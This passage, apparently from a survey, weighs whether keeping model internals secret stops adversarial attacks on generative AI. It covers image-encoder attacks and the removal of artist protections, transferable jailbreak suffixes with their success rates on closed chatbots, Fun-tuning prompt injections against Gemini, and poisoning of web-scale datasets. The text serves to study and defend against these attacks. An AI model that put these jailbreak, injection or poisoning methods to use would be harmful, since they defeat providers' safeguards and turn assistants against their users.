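To count successes automatically, Kos and colleagues had the model reconstruct each altered picture, encoded the reconstruction and gave that code to a classifier. An attack succeeded if the classifier's output was the digit the attacker had chosen. A looser measure counted any change of digit as a success.

The extra reconstruction matters because a picture can fool the classifier without fooling the generator. When the team used the added classifier to alter MNIST pictures with 4 as the target, it classified every altered picture as a 4. But none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5.

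The latent attack did much better on MNIST. Every picture aimed at a 0, a 2 or a 6 came out as intended, whatever the original digit. None of those aimed at an 8 did, although most changed into some other digit. The target was a single 8 chosen at random, which may have been a poor choice. When the team instead aimed at the average code of all the 8s in the training set, between 12 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the original digit. The attack through the model's own loss performed about as well on MNIST as the latent attack.

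SVHN was harder to attack. The latent attack succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time when the target digit was a 5, but only 5 to 14 per cent when it was an 8. The attack through the model's own loss never exceeded 13 per cent for any pair of digits, and the team found no setting at which the classifier attack was effective. The changes were also not always subtle, since two of the 12 altered house numbers that the team displayed already looked like the target digit before the model reconstructed them.

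CelebA is a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Faces don't fall into natural classes, so the team judged these results by eye. Most reconstructions resembled the target face. On this dataset, the attack that used the model's own loss gave better results than the latent attack, with slightly smaller changes to the images.

All three attacks required a copy of the model, but the latent attack needed only its encoder and a picture of what the attacker wanted the receiver to see. In the compression scenario, every sender must have the encoder, so the developer would struggle to keep it secret.

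### Searching for a bad latent code

Some generators have no encoder, and their users supply the latent code directly or indirectly. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, showed that an attacker can search for a code that makes such a generator produce a picture unlike anything in its training data. The attacker chooses a target picture t and solves:

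minimise d(t, G(z)) + ρ(z) over z

G is the generator, z the latent code and d a measure of the difference between two pictures. The penalty ρ makes the code look genuine by comparing the average, spread and some higher moments of its entries with those of the distribution from which genuine codes come. Without it, the search might settle on unusual values, and the service could reject the code before generating anything.

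Pasquini and colleagues tried to make image generators reproduce 128 pictures of subjects the generators weren't trained to produce, including faces, shoes and written characters. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the input codes passed a standard statistical test for genuineness. Picture quality varied more. For generators trained on CIFAR-10, the average squared error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0037 when the code grew from 100 to 512 entries. Generators trained on coloured digits couldn't reproduce the targets, probably because their training pictures were too alike. One other generator design also resisted the attack.

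The attacker could use this to fill a website's public gallery with offensive pictures made by the site's own generator. The search needs access to the generator's gradients, which Pasquini and colleagues considered realistic because many web services ran the generator on the user's computer or used a published one.

Hiding a model's weights might not be enough if users can still set the latent code. Sun and colleagues describe a membership inference attack that searches for latent codes without access to the model's gradients, which it estimates from the effects of small changes to the code. A service can avoid the problem by choosing the code itself. It could also check the finished picture, a stronger defence that Pasquini and colleagues mention but didn't test.

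### Using the attack to protect pictures

PhotoGuard applies the latent attack for a photographer's benefit. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, wanted to stop people from downloading a stranger's photograph and using a diffusion model to put that person in a false scene. Before posting a photograph x, its owner adds a change δ that solves:

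minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_grey‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

z_grey is the code for a plain grey picture. The limit allows each colour value to change by at most 16 of its 255 steps, so the photograph looks almost the same to a person. But the editing model receives a code close to z_grey, which contains little information about the real scene.

The editing model still follows its text prompt. In one example, the team asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn two men watching tennis into two men at a wedding. The edit of the protected photograph had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits. A stronger version of PhotoGuard targets the finished picture instead of the code, and it removed the suits as well. This version computes gradients through the repeated denoising steps. Doing so for every step exhausted the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so the team used only a few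 steps.

Salman and colleagues then compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of the originals. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the edits scored 0.58 with the encoder version and 0.50 with the stronger one. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75.

Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) described in *Glaze*, protects an artist's style. A copier typically fine-tunes a generator on a few dozen of the artist's pictures and then requests new ones in the same style. Glaze first uses a style-transfer model Ω to repaint each picture in a different style T, such as that of Van Gogh, while keeping the subject. It then solves:

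minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

Φ is the image encoder, or feature extractor, Dist is the distance between two codes, and p limits how visible the change is. Both pictures show the same subject, so the change mostly shifts the style. A generator trained on the altered image learns the wrong style. Glaze is therefore partly a poisoning attack, like its companion tool Nightshade, but it computes the change as an evasion attack on the encoder.

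In a survey about pictures by four working artists, artists rated the protection successful in 94.3 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent when the pictures had no protection. Protecting a single picture took 1.2 minutes on a graphics processor and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary one.

### Why a published encoder makes this easy

A small change works because it adds up over many pixels. Suppose one entry of the code is a sum of 10,000 pixel values, each weighted by either 0.01 or −0.01. Someone who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the entry, which raises it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the entry by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. This is why random noise did so little in the tests by Kos and Salman.

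Real encoders are more complex than simple sums, but their gradients still show which way to change each pixel, as in other evasion attacks. PhotoGuard repeats this calculation 200 times for each picture. Someone without the encoder could try to estimate the gradients from queries, but an editing service returns the finished picture, not the code the encoder produced, so they would also have to infer from the edit how the code changed.

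### Whether the changes work on an unknown encoder

The alternative is to compute the change on a public encoder and hope that it transfers to the copier's. Shan and colleagues tested this by protecting pictures with one encoder and having the copier use another. Artists rated the protection successful in more than 90 per cent of cases, even when the encoders differed in architecture and training data.

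*Glaze* also reports a test on Scenario.gg, a commercial service that learned a style from uploaded pictures and didn't disclose its model. The protection succeeded in 92.5 per cent of cases for the working artists. This is weaker evidence of transfer to an unknown model than it seems. *Glaze* elsewhere lists Scenario.gg among the developments powered by Stable Diffusion, so the service's undisclosed encoder may have been Stable Diffusion's public one.

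*MIRAGE* (2026) tested existing protections for photographs against powerful image editors that users can reach only through an API, and found that the protections failed. It proposes false moderation instead, which means getting the service's safety checks to reject the picture. This finding doesn't strictly conflict with the Glaze result, because Glaze disrupts a generator that trains on the pictures, whereas an editor only processes a picture once. The closed editors of 2026 may also have much less in common with public encoders than the models of 2022 had with one another.

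Salman and colleagues had warned that no change to an image would transfer perfectly, and that theirs might not work on later versions of the same model.

### Removing the protection

Even with the right encoder, protection has to survive whatever someone who copies the picture does to it. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that after ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, an AI editor could alter a photograph protected by PhotoGuard and still keep its subject. A stronger protective change survives compression better, but *DCT-Shield* (2025) points out that it makes the picture visibly noisy. That paper proposes a defence that works in the frequency domain, as JPEG does.

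Hönig, Rando and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the tools for artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They protected pictures by ten artists with Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Five people compared each imitation with one made from unprotected pictures and chose the better. They would choose the imitation made from protected pictures half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

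Glaze did worse than its developers had reported even before anyone tried to remove it. People preferred the imitations made from protected pictures 30 per cent of the time, whereas Glaze's original results implied 10 per cent at most. Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to their fine-tuning script, which was standard but differed slightly from the Glaze team's, and artists can't control which script a copier uses.

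Noisy Upscaling, the most effective way to remove the protection, adds random noise to each picture and then runs a public tool that enlarges pictures and cleans up noise. The tool also removes much of the protective change. With this method, the median rate across artists exceeded 40 per cent for all three protections. When the researchers tried four removal methods and kept the best result for each picture, the imitations from protected pictures won more than half the comparisons.

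Noisy Upscaling needs no knowledge of the encoder or the protection tool, so a copier could use it with a closed generator that offers fine-tuning through an API. One of the other methods used the generator's internals but had no significant advantage. Secrecy about the protection did not help either. Glaze's code was not public, so Hönig and colleagues treated the released Windows program as a black box.

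Paid online workers made the comparisons, because most of the artists the team approached didn't want to take part in a study critical of the tools. Artists might notice differences that these workers missed, although customers might miss them too. Protection varied widely between artists, and none of the tools lets an artist check how well it works for them.

Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets the removal methods in the study. Version 2.0 and an updated Mist, both released after the user study, had not stopped those methods. Shan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a later technique might defeat Glaze, and described it as a first step while artists waited for legal protection. Hönig and colleagues object that an update can't protect pictures already online. The artist always has to choose a protection first, and a copier can save the protected picture and wait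 for a better removal method.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting and removing the protective changes that tools such as Nightshade make to pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. A neural network is trained to reconstruct only the protective pattern, not the subject of the picture. If the pattern has enough entropy (roughly, variation), LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. This works because existing tools produce changes with a regular structure. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98 per cent accuracy. LightShed can also reconstruct Glaze's changes, but that figure doesn't apply to Glaze.

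LightShed depends on access to the protection tools because it learns from pairs of clean and protected pictures. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research, which makes misuse a little harder. But *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used general image models that don't need such pairs. In one test, it cleaned pictures with the public model FLUX and beat INSIGHT, an earlier attack, on accuracy and image quality. Keeping a protection tool within its team would therefore prevent artists from using it and still leave it vulnerable.

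### What withholding an encoder would achieve

A developer can keep an encoder secret only if nobody else has published it. Many products build on Stable Diffusion, whose encoder is public, and putting that encoder inside a closed service does not make it secret again. An attacker can use the public encoder to compute changes to an image once, then use the altered image on every product that contains the encoder.

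A developer might instead publish a generator's decoder and withhold its encoder, since people who only want new pictures don't need the encoder. This would probably give little protection, because anyone with the decoder can generate unlimited pairs of codes and pictures and train a replacement encoder on them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a membership inference attack that trained an encoder for someone else's generator in much this way. It is less certain that image changes computed on the replacement would fool the original, but both encoders would have learned the same task.

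An encoder that is both secret and unusual offers more protection, as the failure of existing tools on closed editors suggests, and would make the kitten attack harder. A company that compresses customers' pictures handles each one after the attacker has finished with it, so it could also add noise and clean the picture before encoding it, as Hönig's copiers did. Kos and colleagues left defences to future work. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could try to design a change that survives it.

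Withholding encoders hinders artists and photographers, who need one to compute the changes that protect their pictures, while people removing those changes need only noise and a public image model. Salman and colleagues therefore proposed that developers offer a service that protects pictures against their own models. Developers would also train each new model to respond to the old protective changes, in effect a harmless backdoor, so that pictures already online stayed protected. The service could return protected pictures without revealing the encoder. But someone copying the pictures could still switch to a competitor's model, or send the service thousands of pictures and use the results to train a remover like LightShed.

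## Adversarial text computed from open weights and from a fine-tuning service

An attacker can try to fool a private image model by computing a change to an image with a public encoder and hoping that it transfers. People who attack closed chatbots can do much the same with text. They need a way to tell whether one string of tokens works better than another, and researchers have found two ways to do this without the target's weights. They can use the gradients of open models or the training loss that a company's fine-tuning service reports to its customers.

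### Why gradients help when the input is text

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to attack the refusals of closed ones. They searched for a suffix, a short string added after a forbidden request, that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer the request.

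Although tokens are discrete, the gradient is useful because a language model turns each one into a vector first. Let e be the vector of the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to e. Swapping the tokens changes the loss by roughly:

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

Suppose the current token has the vector (1, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). Replacing it with a token at (0, 1) gives an estimated change of +1.5, so that swap would probably make the attack worse. A token at (2, 1) gives −0.5, so that swap is worth testing.

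With a 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and one backward pass estimates how each would change the loss. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and swapping a token is a large one, so the attacker still has to measure the true loss for a shortlist of swaps.

How an attacker uses the gradient also matters. Zou and colleagues compared four methods by trying to make Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, produce 100 harmful strings exactly. Two methods that treated tokens as continuous values succeeded on none. AutoPrompt, an older method that shortlists token swaps at one position at a time, succeeded on 25, and the team's own method, which considers all positions together, succeeded on 88. On Llama 2 7B, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3 and the team's method on 57.

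### The transfer results of 2023

A single suffix could work for many requests. Zou and colleagues computed one suffix for 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. With Vicuna, it succeeded on 98 per cent of the new requests. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 2, the success rate was 84 per cent.

They then tested suffixes from open models on closed ones, using 388 harmful requests. Some suffixes came from two sizes of Vicuna, and another from Vicuna and Guanaco, a second open model. The last column counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked.

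| Target | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The only thing the attackers needed from the closed models was their replies. The attack's success rates on different models aren't strictly comparable, because it had eight chances per request to get a harmful answer from PaLM 2. But the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 is far too large for such differences in testing to explain.

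Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. The choice of open model mattered, since adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent while slightly lowering it on GPT-4. In another test, suffixes computed on Llama models trained on Claude's answers did better than the alternatives. That result is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether training on Claude's answers made Claude itself easier to attack.

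During a run of 500 steps, transfer to closed models improved in the first half and then got worse, probably because the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the open models.

### Why suffixes now transfer poorly

On newer closed models, *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 1 to 22 per cent for transferred suffixes on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 per cent on GPT-4.1 and zero on GPT-5. Neither team tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), however, reports high success rates on closed frontier models for conversational attacks developed on a single open model.

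Safety training may explain part of the decline in suffixes. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and examined what the successful ones did inside the model. They used the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones:

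v = mean(activations on harmful requests) − mean(activations on harmless requests)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. Ball and colleagues found that the suffixes that transferred best pushed the activations strongly away from v. Activations that started close to v were harder to push far enough away. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

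Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, also worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. If this holds more widely, suffixes from open models with weak safety training should work poorly on commercial models with much more of it. But the four models tested had only 1 to 13 billion parameters, and outsiders can't check this on a closed model because they can't measure its refusal direction.

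Lian and colleagues instead attribute most of their failed attacks to filters outside the model. They say GPT-5 often began writing a harmful answer before a separate filter stopped it. According to the refusal message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter, so the message doesn't confirm this account. Filters can be effective, though. Du and colleagues tested five suffix-based attacks on three open models, and the average success rate was 53 per cent without a defence. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, two models that judge requests or answers, lowered it to 1 per cent or less. LlamaGuard, another such model, lowered it only to about 25 per cent. WildGuard and GuardReasoner added between 2 and 12 seconds of delay and needed roughly 16 to 29 gigabytes of extra memory.

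A third possibility is that closed models have become less like the open models attackers practise on. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred more often between models with similar internal representations. Distilling one model into another generally made the two more similar and increased transfer. This fits the idea that Vicuna was a good stand-in for ChatGPT because it had learned from ChatGPT's answers. It also suggests that a distilled copy of a commercial model might be a better stand-in than any public model. If so, measures against distillation could also make jailbreaks harder to prepare, although these experiments didn't test that.

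All three explanations may be partly right. To separate them, someone would have to run the same suffixes on a closed model with its filters switched off, which only the provider can do, and then repeat the test with surrogates of varying similarity. Secrecy matters only under the third explanation, where the protection comes from keeping attackers away from anything that resembles the model. Filters and better safety training would work just as well on a model whose design everyone knew, as long as attackers had to go through the company's service.

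### What an attack costs with and without the weights

An attack can succeed and still take more computing than it is worth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs to make a model comply with half of 200 harmful requests. They compared three kinds of attack on open models. The gradient attack used Zou and colleagues' method, which requires the weights. In the rewriting attack, a second language model revised the request after seeing the target's reply and a yes-or-no verdict on it. The template attack disguised the request with one of eight ready-made templates and needed no feedback.

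The table gives the computation per request in trillions of arithmetic operations. "Not reached" means the attack succeeded on fewer than half the requests within ten steps.

| Target | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before later training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
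| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack, which needed the weights, took the most computing in every row where it reached the halfway mark. On the finished Tulu model, it took about 20 times as much as the templates. Gradient attacks need so much computing because the attacker has to test many candidate strings at each step. An attacker with only a customer's access could therefore have used a method that takes less computing than the one that withholding weights prevents. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing, which is more direct.

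The attacks also took little computing time in absolute terms. A gradient attack on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The other attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request.

Safety training had mixed effects. Tulu was hardest to attack after it had trained on example answers, and the two later stages made it easier to attack again. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that reinforcement learning did little to reward continued refusal. For Qwen3 4B, extra safety training reduced the success of the rewriting attack from 98 to 75 per cent but raised that of the gradient attack from 36 to 67 per cent. The training had used adversarial requests in ordinary language, so it may not have prepared the model for strings of nonsense. This is some evidence against the view that better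 safety training alone explains why suffixes fail on newer models. Protection also varied by subject, and the hardest category of harm took about five times as much effort to attack as the easiest.

Larger models gave the most protection against the gradient attack, which was the most expensive. Its cost rose 20-fold from the smallest to the largest version of Qwen 2.5, while the cost of the template attacks rose less than threefold.

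The limit of ten steps puts the gradient attack at a disadvantage, since Zou and colleagues ran theirs for 500. A longer run might have reached some of the targets marked "not reached". An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and such judges make mistakes.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer by computing suffixes on an open model and using them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed one. The success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off at 15 per cent. They name Qwen 2.5 0.5B as the surrogate in their results but a version of Tulu in their description of the method, so it isn't clear how similar the surrogate was to the target. They did not test any closed frontier models. Still, the levelling off agrees with Zou and colleagues' finding, in longer runs, that once a suffix works well on the surrogate, further computing there does little to improve the attack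 on the target.

### Prompt injection and a number from Google

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In the form that matters most here, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as they would be in a jailbreak. For example, instructions hidden in an email might cause an assistant that summarises messages to send the user's other emails to a stranger. The danger grows as developers give models access to more tools and accounts.

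Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, improved such injections for Google's Gemini models without a surrogate, using feedback from Gemini's fine-tuning service. A developer sends such a service pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and the company trains a version of its model on them. The service reports the loss during training so that the developer can see whether the model is learning.

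Loss normally falls during training because the weights change. The learning rate controls the size of each change, and Google let developers set it so low that the model barely changed. The reported loss therefore showed roughly how likely the original model was to produce a particular output from a particular input, both chosen by the developer.

In one example, the input was an instruction to repeat "quick brown fox". The loss was 16.1 when the developer's desired output was the correct phrase, 41.7 when its first word was wrong, and 75.7 when all of it was garbled. An attacker can use the same measurement to see how close an injection is to producing the reply they want. Providers had restricted the log-probabilities in their ordinary APIs partly to withhold this kind of information, but the fine-tuning service exposed some of it.

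### How well the loss worked as a guide

Google hadn't published its formula for the loss, so Labunets and colleagues had to work out what the number meant. They proposed that, for an input x and an output y:

loss ≈ K(x) − log p(y | x)

An attacker wants to know the second term, but K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the input. Two versions of an injection are different inputs, so K can change between them and make the worse version look better. The second term grows with the length of the output and K doesn't, so changes in K should matter less for long outputs.

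To test this, the team compared the loss with average log-probabilities from Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, assuming that both services used the same model. Across ten open-ended questions, the two measures agreed almost perfectly when the outputs were long.

Short outputs needed a different test, so the team took quiz questions with short, well-known answers and made ten slightly altered versions of each. They used the loss to pick the best version, then checked where that version ranked by log-probability. They repeated this 100 times for each question. The version they picked wasn't always the best, but it was usually among the top few. The service also returned the losses in shuffled order, but the shuffle was the same for every job of a given size, and the team reconstructed it with only 7 to 8 per cent of the positions wrong.

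For the attack, they took 40 injections from PurpleLlama, Meta's public set of security tests. They left each instruction unchanged and searched for text to put around it. Their grading was stricter than the original because a reply that alerted the user to the injection counted as a failure.

They also ran the search with random numbers in place of the losses, keeping the rest of the method the same, including the final check of which attempts had worked.

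| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with the reported loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Time per injection with the loss | 60 hours | 15 hours |

The loss accounted for a little over half of the improvement on each model (21.5 of 37.8 points on Flash and 20.7 of 39.5 on Pro). The rest came from trying many variations and keeping the best. Some of that may be luck, since the team reported the highest score each injection reached at any stage of the search, but such luck would affect both searches.

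Success depended on the injection's purpose. Attempts to send users to a false password page worked only about 10 per cent of the time on Flash and 20 per cent on Pro. Injections that gave a false output for a piece of code succeeded 40 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. The team also tried the injections from Flash on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those made with the loss succeeded 89.0 per cent of the time and those made with random numbers 85.5 per cent, so the leak made little difference there. The newer model may have been more likely to follow instructions, including an attacker's.

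The attack was slow but cheap. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which Google provided free at the time, and the whole set cost less than $10 in other fees. Google had earlier reported success rates of 0 to 9 per cent for its own automated attacks on Gemini 1.5, even with internal access and 15 million queries. Its testers were looking for universal text that would make the model disclose sensitive information, which is harder than tailoring text to each case.

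### Google's fix and what developers need

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate, so training now alters the model enough to make the measurement less precise. It also made the service process at least four examples at a time, so a customer who sends four different examples gets one loss figure for the group and can't tell which had the lowest loss.

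Developers still need the loss, because if it stops falling, they may have chosen poor settings or have too little data. Without it, they would have to finish training and test the model to discover this. They also have good reasons to control the learning rate, since the best value depends on the size of the dataset and a low one often makes training steadier. Labunets and colleagues therefore doubted that limits on these settings were a good general solution. Companies spend a lot to offer fine-tuning, and they lose the benefit if developers find the service too restrictive.

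Google's fix is a compromise that lets developers still watch the loss fall over a training run but gives them less control and no longer shows them the loss for each example. Developers with only a few dozen examples probably lose the most, because a mislabelled example is harder to find when its loss is combined with three others. The published results date from before the change, so they don't show how well the attack works after it.

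The alternatives that Labunets and colleagues considered were weaker. Shuffling the losses differently each time would slow an attacker but not prevent the attack. Google could scan the uploaded data for suspicious text, but attackers can disguise it, and the jobs in this study looked like ordinary fine-tuning. The team demonstrated the attack only on Gemini, but they found that some other companies' services had settings that did not rule out a similar attack. OpenAI had raised its minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the team reported anything to it.

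### When the only feedback is yes or no

Even if a provider withheld every score, an attacker could still see whether an attempt had worked, and sometimes that has been enough. The search that Labunets and colleagues ran with random numbers had only that check to guide its final choice, but it still raised the success rate by 16 to 19 points. It took about 15 minutes per injection instead of 15 to 60 hours because it didn't have to wait for fine-tuning jobs. When GPT-3.5 still refused some of the requests Zou and colleagues tested, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

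The rewriting attack in Ehghaghi's study used the model's visible replies, which contain more information than a yes or no, to choose its next attempt. It succeeded on 97 per cent of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 73 per cent for the gradient attack. The same type of attack is less successful against strong commercial defences. In tests by Lian and colleagues, it succeeded 41 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.

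Withholding scores therefore makes some attacks slower or less successful, but it can't replace a model that resists them. For prompt injection, a developer can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do after reading untrusted text. An email assistant that needs the user's approval to send messages is safer even when an injection works, and this protection doesn't depend on keeping the loss secret.

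## Poisoning image generators through public training data

A poisoning attack tampers with a model's training data, whereas an attacker who rewords prompts has to work with the model as its developer released it. Image generators learn mostly from pictures on the public web, where an attacker can post new pictures or take over the web addresses of old ones.

### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

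LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, has five billion entries, each pairing a picture's web address with a caption. It doesn't include the pictures, so anyone training on it has to download them from the websites that host them. According to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, curators publish datasets this way because the pictures take up so much space, several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, and because they may be private or under copyright. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

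The curator collects and filters the images once. A trainer may download them years later and gets whatever each address returns that day, which is often nothing useful. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader that had to handle dead links and error pages disguised as images while collecting 100,000 images from one such list. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) says that researchers who use copies of LAION are probably working with different subsets of it, which makes their experiments hard to reproduce.

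Carlini and colleagues realised that an attacker could exploit this gap. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and the trainer see different pictures at the same address.

### Buying lapsed domains

If the owner of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone can buy the name and put new files at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. Every download of the dataset after the files are replaced includes the new pictures, so the buyer doesn't need to know when someone will download it.

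In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which expired domains were for sale. They then calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The last column gives minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Controlled for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
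| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year. An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60.

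The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the domains, so the team measured how many still did. They bought six domains from each dataset, returned a "not found" message to every request and logged the traffic. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Such downloads continue. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a fresh download of DataComp, which is also distributed as a list of addresses, in April 2026.

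To test whether so few pictures could do harm, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and used it to train a CLIP model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, it made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. Both attacks change how a model classifies one picture, which is a much narrower goal than changing what a generator produces.

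Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack on Conceptual Captions 3M or LAION-400M, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

The second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from regular snapshots of a website. Wikipedia is the main example. Developers mostly use its text to train language models, but some image datasets list pictures from its articles.

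Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but editors often undo the damage within minutes. Developers, however, train on official snapshots, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot process reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The process copied articles in a known order and at a steady rate, so an attacker could predict when it would reach article i:

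tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, and the bracketed term is the time the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. If the previous snapshot took 9 hours and 20 minutes and the new one starts at 01:00, the attacker expects the article to be copied at 10:20. Most of the team's predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles, after allowing for edits that would miss the snapshot used as training data and edits that would be undone before it was taken. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest estimate was 25.3 per cent. They calculated these figures from past edits and did not edit Wikipedia themselves. Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried this on a large scale.

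Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would stay out of the snapshot for about 90 per cent of articles. Secrecy works well here because Wikipedia would withhold only the timing, which its readers don't need. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and add trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

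### What checksums fix and what they break

For lists of addresses, the curator can publish a checksum with each entry, which is a short code computed from the picture file by a function such as SHA-256. The trainer recomputes the code from the downloaded file and discards the file if the codes differ. Even a one-pixel change gives a different code, so an attacker who takes over a lapsed domain cannot use it to insert altered pictures into the training data.

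Websites also resize and recompress pictures for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with one from 2023. Of 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same checksum. A trainer who rejected every mismatch would therefore discard 62 per cent of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash.

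Checksums also help only if people verify them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had checksums, but nearly all the popular download scripts ignored them. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets published checksums, and the team added an optional check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests the team had logged. Three large datasets released later had no checksums.

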